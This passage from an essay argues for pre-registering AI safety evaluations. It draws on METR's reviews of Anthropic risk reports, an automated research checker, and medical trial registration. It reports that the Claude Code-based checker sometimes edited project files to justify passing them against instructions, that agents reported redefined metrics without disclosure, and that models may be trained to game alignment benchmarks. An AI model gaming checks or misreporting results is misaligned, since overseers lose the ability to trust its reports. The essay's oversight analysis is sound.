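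METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's report didn't adequately show this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating research. The five dissenting answers were public in the model's system card, but only someone in correspondence with Anthropic could have learned about the missing one.

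In October, another review drew on private evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the internal version of Anthropic's August report for METR. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with only the public report would have missed this, however carefully they checked it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while Anthropic checked the text.

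METR had more access for a third review, in November, but readers saw less of the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot judge whether it chose the right one.

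### Automated checking

An audit of this kind takes hours, and AI could do part of the work. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a checker on Anthropic's Claude Code and tried it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and ten by people. The checker read each report, ran the code, tried to reproduce the results, and tested whether they held for new models or data. It then answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions, including whether the code did what the plan described. The failure rate on that question was 23%.

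Human experts filled in the same checklists, and the checker agreed with them more than 80% of the time. It caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts found and flagged 51 others. If all 51 were real and the two searches were independent, the usual estimate of how many failures both missed is 51 × 20 / 67, or about 15. The true number is probably higher, because failures that are hard for people to find are often hard for software too.

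One of the 51 was an undisclosed change of metric. An agent reported the correlation between a circuit's outputs and the full model's, but calculated it from only the first 20 examples. The correlation was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full data, so the shortcut made the result look worse. The experts caught a similar problem that the checker missed, in which an agent presented a neuron's score on one translation task as its average over the whole study. An audit has to detect redefined metrics, and in these examples neither the software nor the people did so reliably.

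The agreement figure calls for some caution. The three human experts were all members of the research team, and only one checked each project, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. Many items are also easy to pass. About 27% of the consistency checks failed, so a checker that passed everything would have agreed with the verdicts on them about 73% of the time. In early runs, the checker sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files.

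Agreement fell to about 45% when the checker could not see or run the code. System cards rarely come with code, so an automated reader would probably do poorly at judging whether a card's results are right. Matching a list of planned metrics to a published list is easier and needs no code, but Bai and colleagues did not test it separately. Software could reasonably do the first comparison, as long as a person confirms every discrepancy before anyone accuses a developer of switching outcomes.

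### How medicine made registration normal

The quality of an audit is limited by the quality of the plan it checks against, and medical researchers did not register plans in large numbers until journals required it. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of *NEJM*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, announced that its journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. Starting in July 2005, researchers had to register new trials before enrolling the first patient, and they had until that September to register trials already under way. Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran ClinicalTrials.gov, counted 13,153 registered trials in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, an increase of 73%.

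In 2007, the US Congress required sponsors to register most drug and device trials after the earliest phase. Sponsors must register a trial's primary and secondary outcomes within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and generally must post results for those outcomes within a year of finishing the trial. The FDA can fine them more than $10,000 a day if they don't comply.

Researchers have only partly complied with these rules. The 2009 audit by Mathieu and colleagues showed that many still did not register their trials properly under the journals' rule. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre later checked 4,209 trials that owed results under the US law. Only 41% had posted results within the one-year deadline, and 64% had posted them at all. The FDA had not yet fined anyone. Even so, the rules gave auditors most of the dated plans they work from, and outsiders can now see when a trial's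 results are overdue.

The journals succeeded because researchers needed to publish in them. AI developers publish system cards on their own websites and need no editor's approval, so the pressure would have to come from governments, large customers or outside evaluators. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, companies' safety frameworks have already served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A regulator could require a developer to deposit its deciding metric and threshold before the final tests of each model.

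Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make structured, standardized claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify. She adds that developers may have taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks they report. Registration would help with the first problem, since a developer cannot register a test without stating a claim, but it would do nothing for the second. Anthropic says it cannot name the deciding evaluations in advance. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the developer only has to choose the tests before running them on a particular model, not predict which tests will be suitable in two years.

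### A register for AI safety experiments

A forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, proposes a voluntary register linked to a journal. Researchers would submit a plan, and the journal would guarantee to publish the results even if the method failed. Other researchers could then avoid repeating failed ideas. Automated researchers might eventually combine thousands of small null results to forecast how AI systems behave.

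The post's author ultimately rejects the idea because of its many difficulties. Someone competent would have to review the work, because a failed experiment is informative only if the researchers ran it well, and those reviewers may have better uses for their time. Writing up null results takes effort, which might not be worthwhile for publication in a little-known journal. Companies would keep some experiments private. The register might also draw attention to dangerous research, either by listing it or by leaving conspicuous gaps. The author prefers cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results.

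These are good reasons not to found a journal, but they are much weaker reasons not to set up a register that only stores plans. The Open Science Framework already stores dated plans without reviewing them. The post also counts it as a drawback that outsiders could learn something from a registered study with no published result. That is a real drawback when the research idea is dangerous, but it is one of the main benefits when a developer claims its model is safe, because an auditor can ask what happened to the test.

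### Trials that take longer than a release

Some of the best tests don't fit into a release schedule. A co-author of Active Site's trial estimates on METR's website that AI companies have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and planned deployment. Active Site's participants worked in the laboratory for eight weeks, and developers launched four new frontier models in that time. Preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year. The AI Security Institute's tiers of testing reflect the same time pressure. Its automated tests take a few days, and it includes human uplift studies only in its slowest tier, which can take several weeks.

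The co-author proposes running large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using the results to check the quicker benchmarks that developers run on every model in between. The benchmarks are surrogate endpoints, and the trials test whether they still track the outcome of interest. Finding capable staff is a bigger obstacle than cost. The completed trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks, and adding another model costs little once the participants are in place.

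The proposal depends on being able to reverse a release. If a trial shows that a model on the developer's own servers is too helpful to novices, the developer can tighten its safeguards, so a few months of extra risk may be tolerable. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take back the copies. For those models, the developer has to either run the trial before release or rely on results from an earlier model and justify a margin for how much the new one has improved.

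Registration does not cause this delay, since a developer can write its plan while the model is still training, and a team that runs trials twice a year can register the next one months ahead. The plan should also name the result that would trigger stronger safeguards. Because these safeguards take months to develop, the trial's co-author wants developers to build them before a trial shows they are needed.

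### What secrecy and cost should limit

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence private, but few of those reasons apply to the plan. Anthropic could have published its survey question, answer scale and rule for following up without revealing anything about how it trains models. If the tests are dangerous or commercially sensitive, a developer can publish a hash of them and give the file to an evaluator such as METR. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator's account of the results, but they could see for themselves whether the deciding metric had changed. That protection is weak if the developer can veto the evaluator's findings. METR accepted a general veto for its review of the February report while it was still piloting the process, and says it wants to limit developers to redactions in future reviews.

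Registering a plan is easiest to justify for the few claims that decide whether a developer releases a model. Writing a plan for an automated test takes perhaps a few days of staff time. If a developer had to register every exploratory experiment, its researchers would spend much of their time on paperwork, and auditors would have to search through thousands of trivial plans for the few that mattered.
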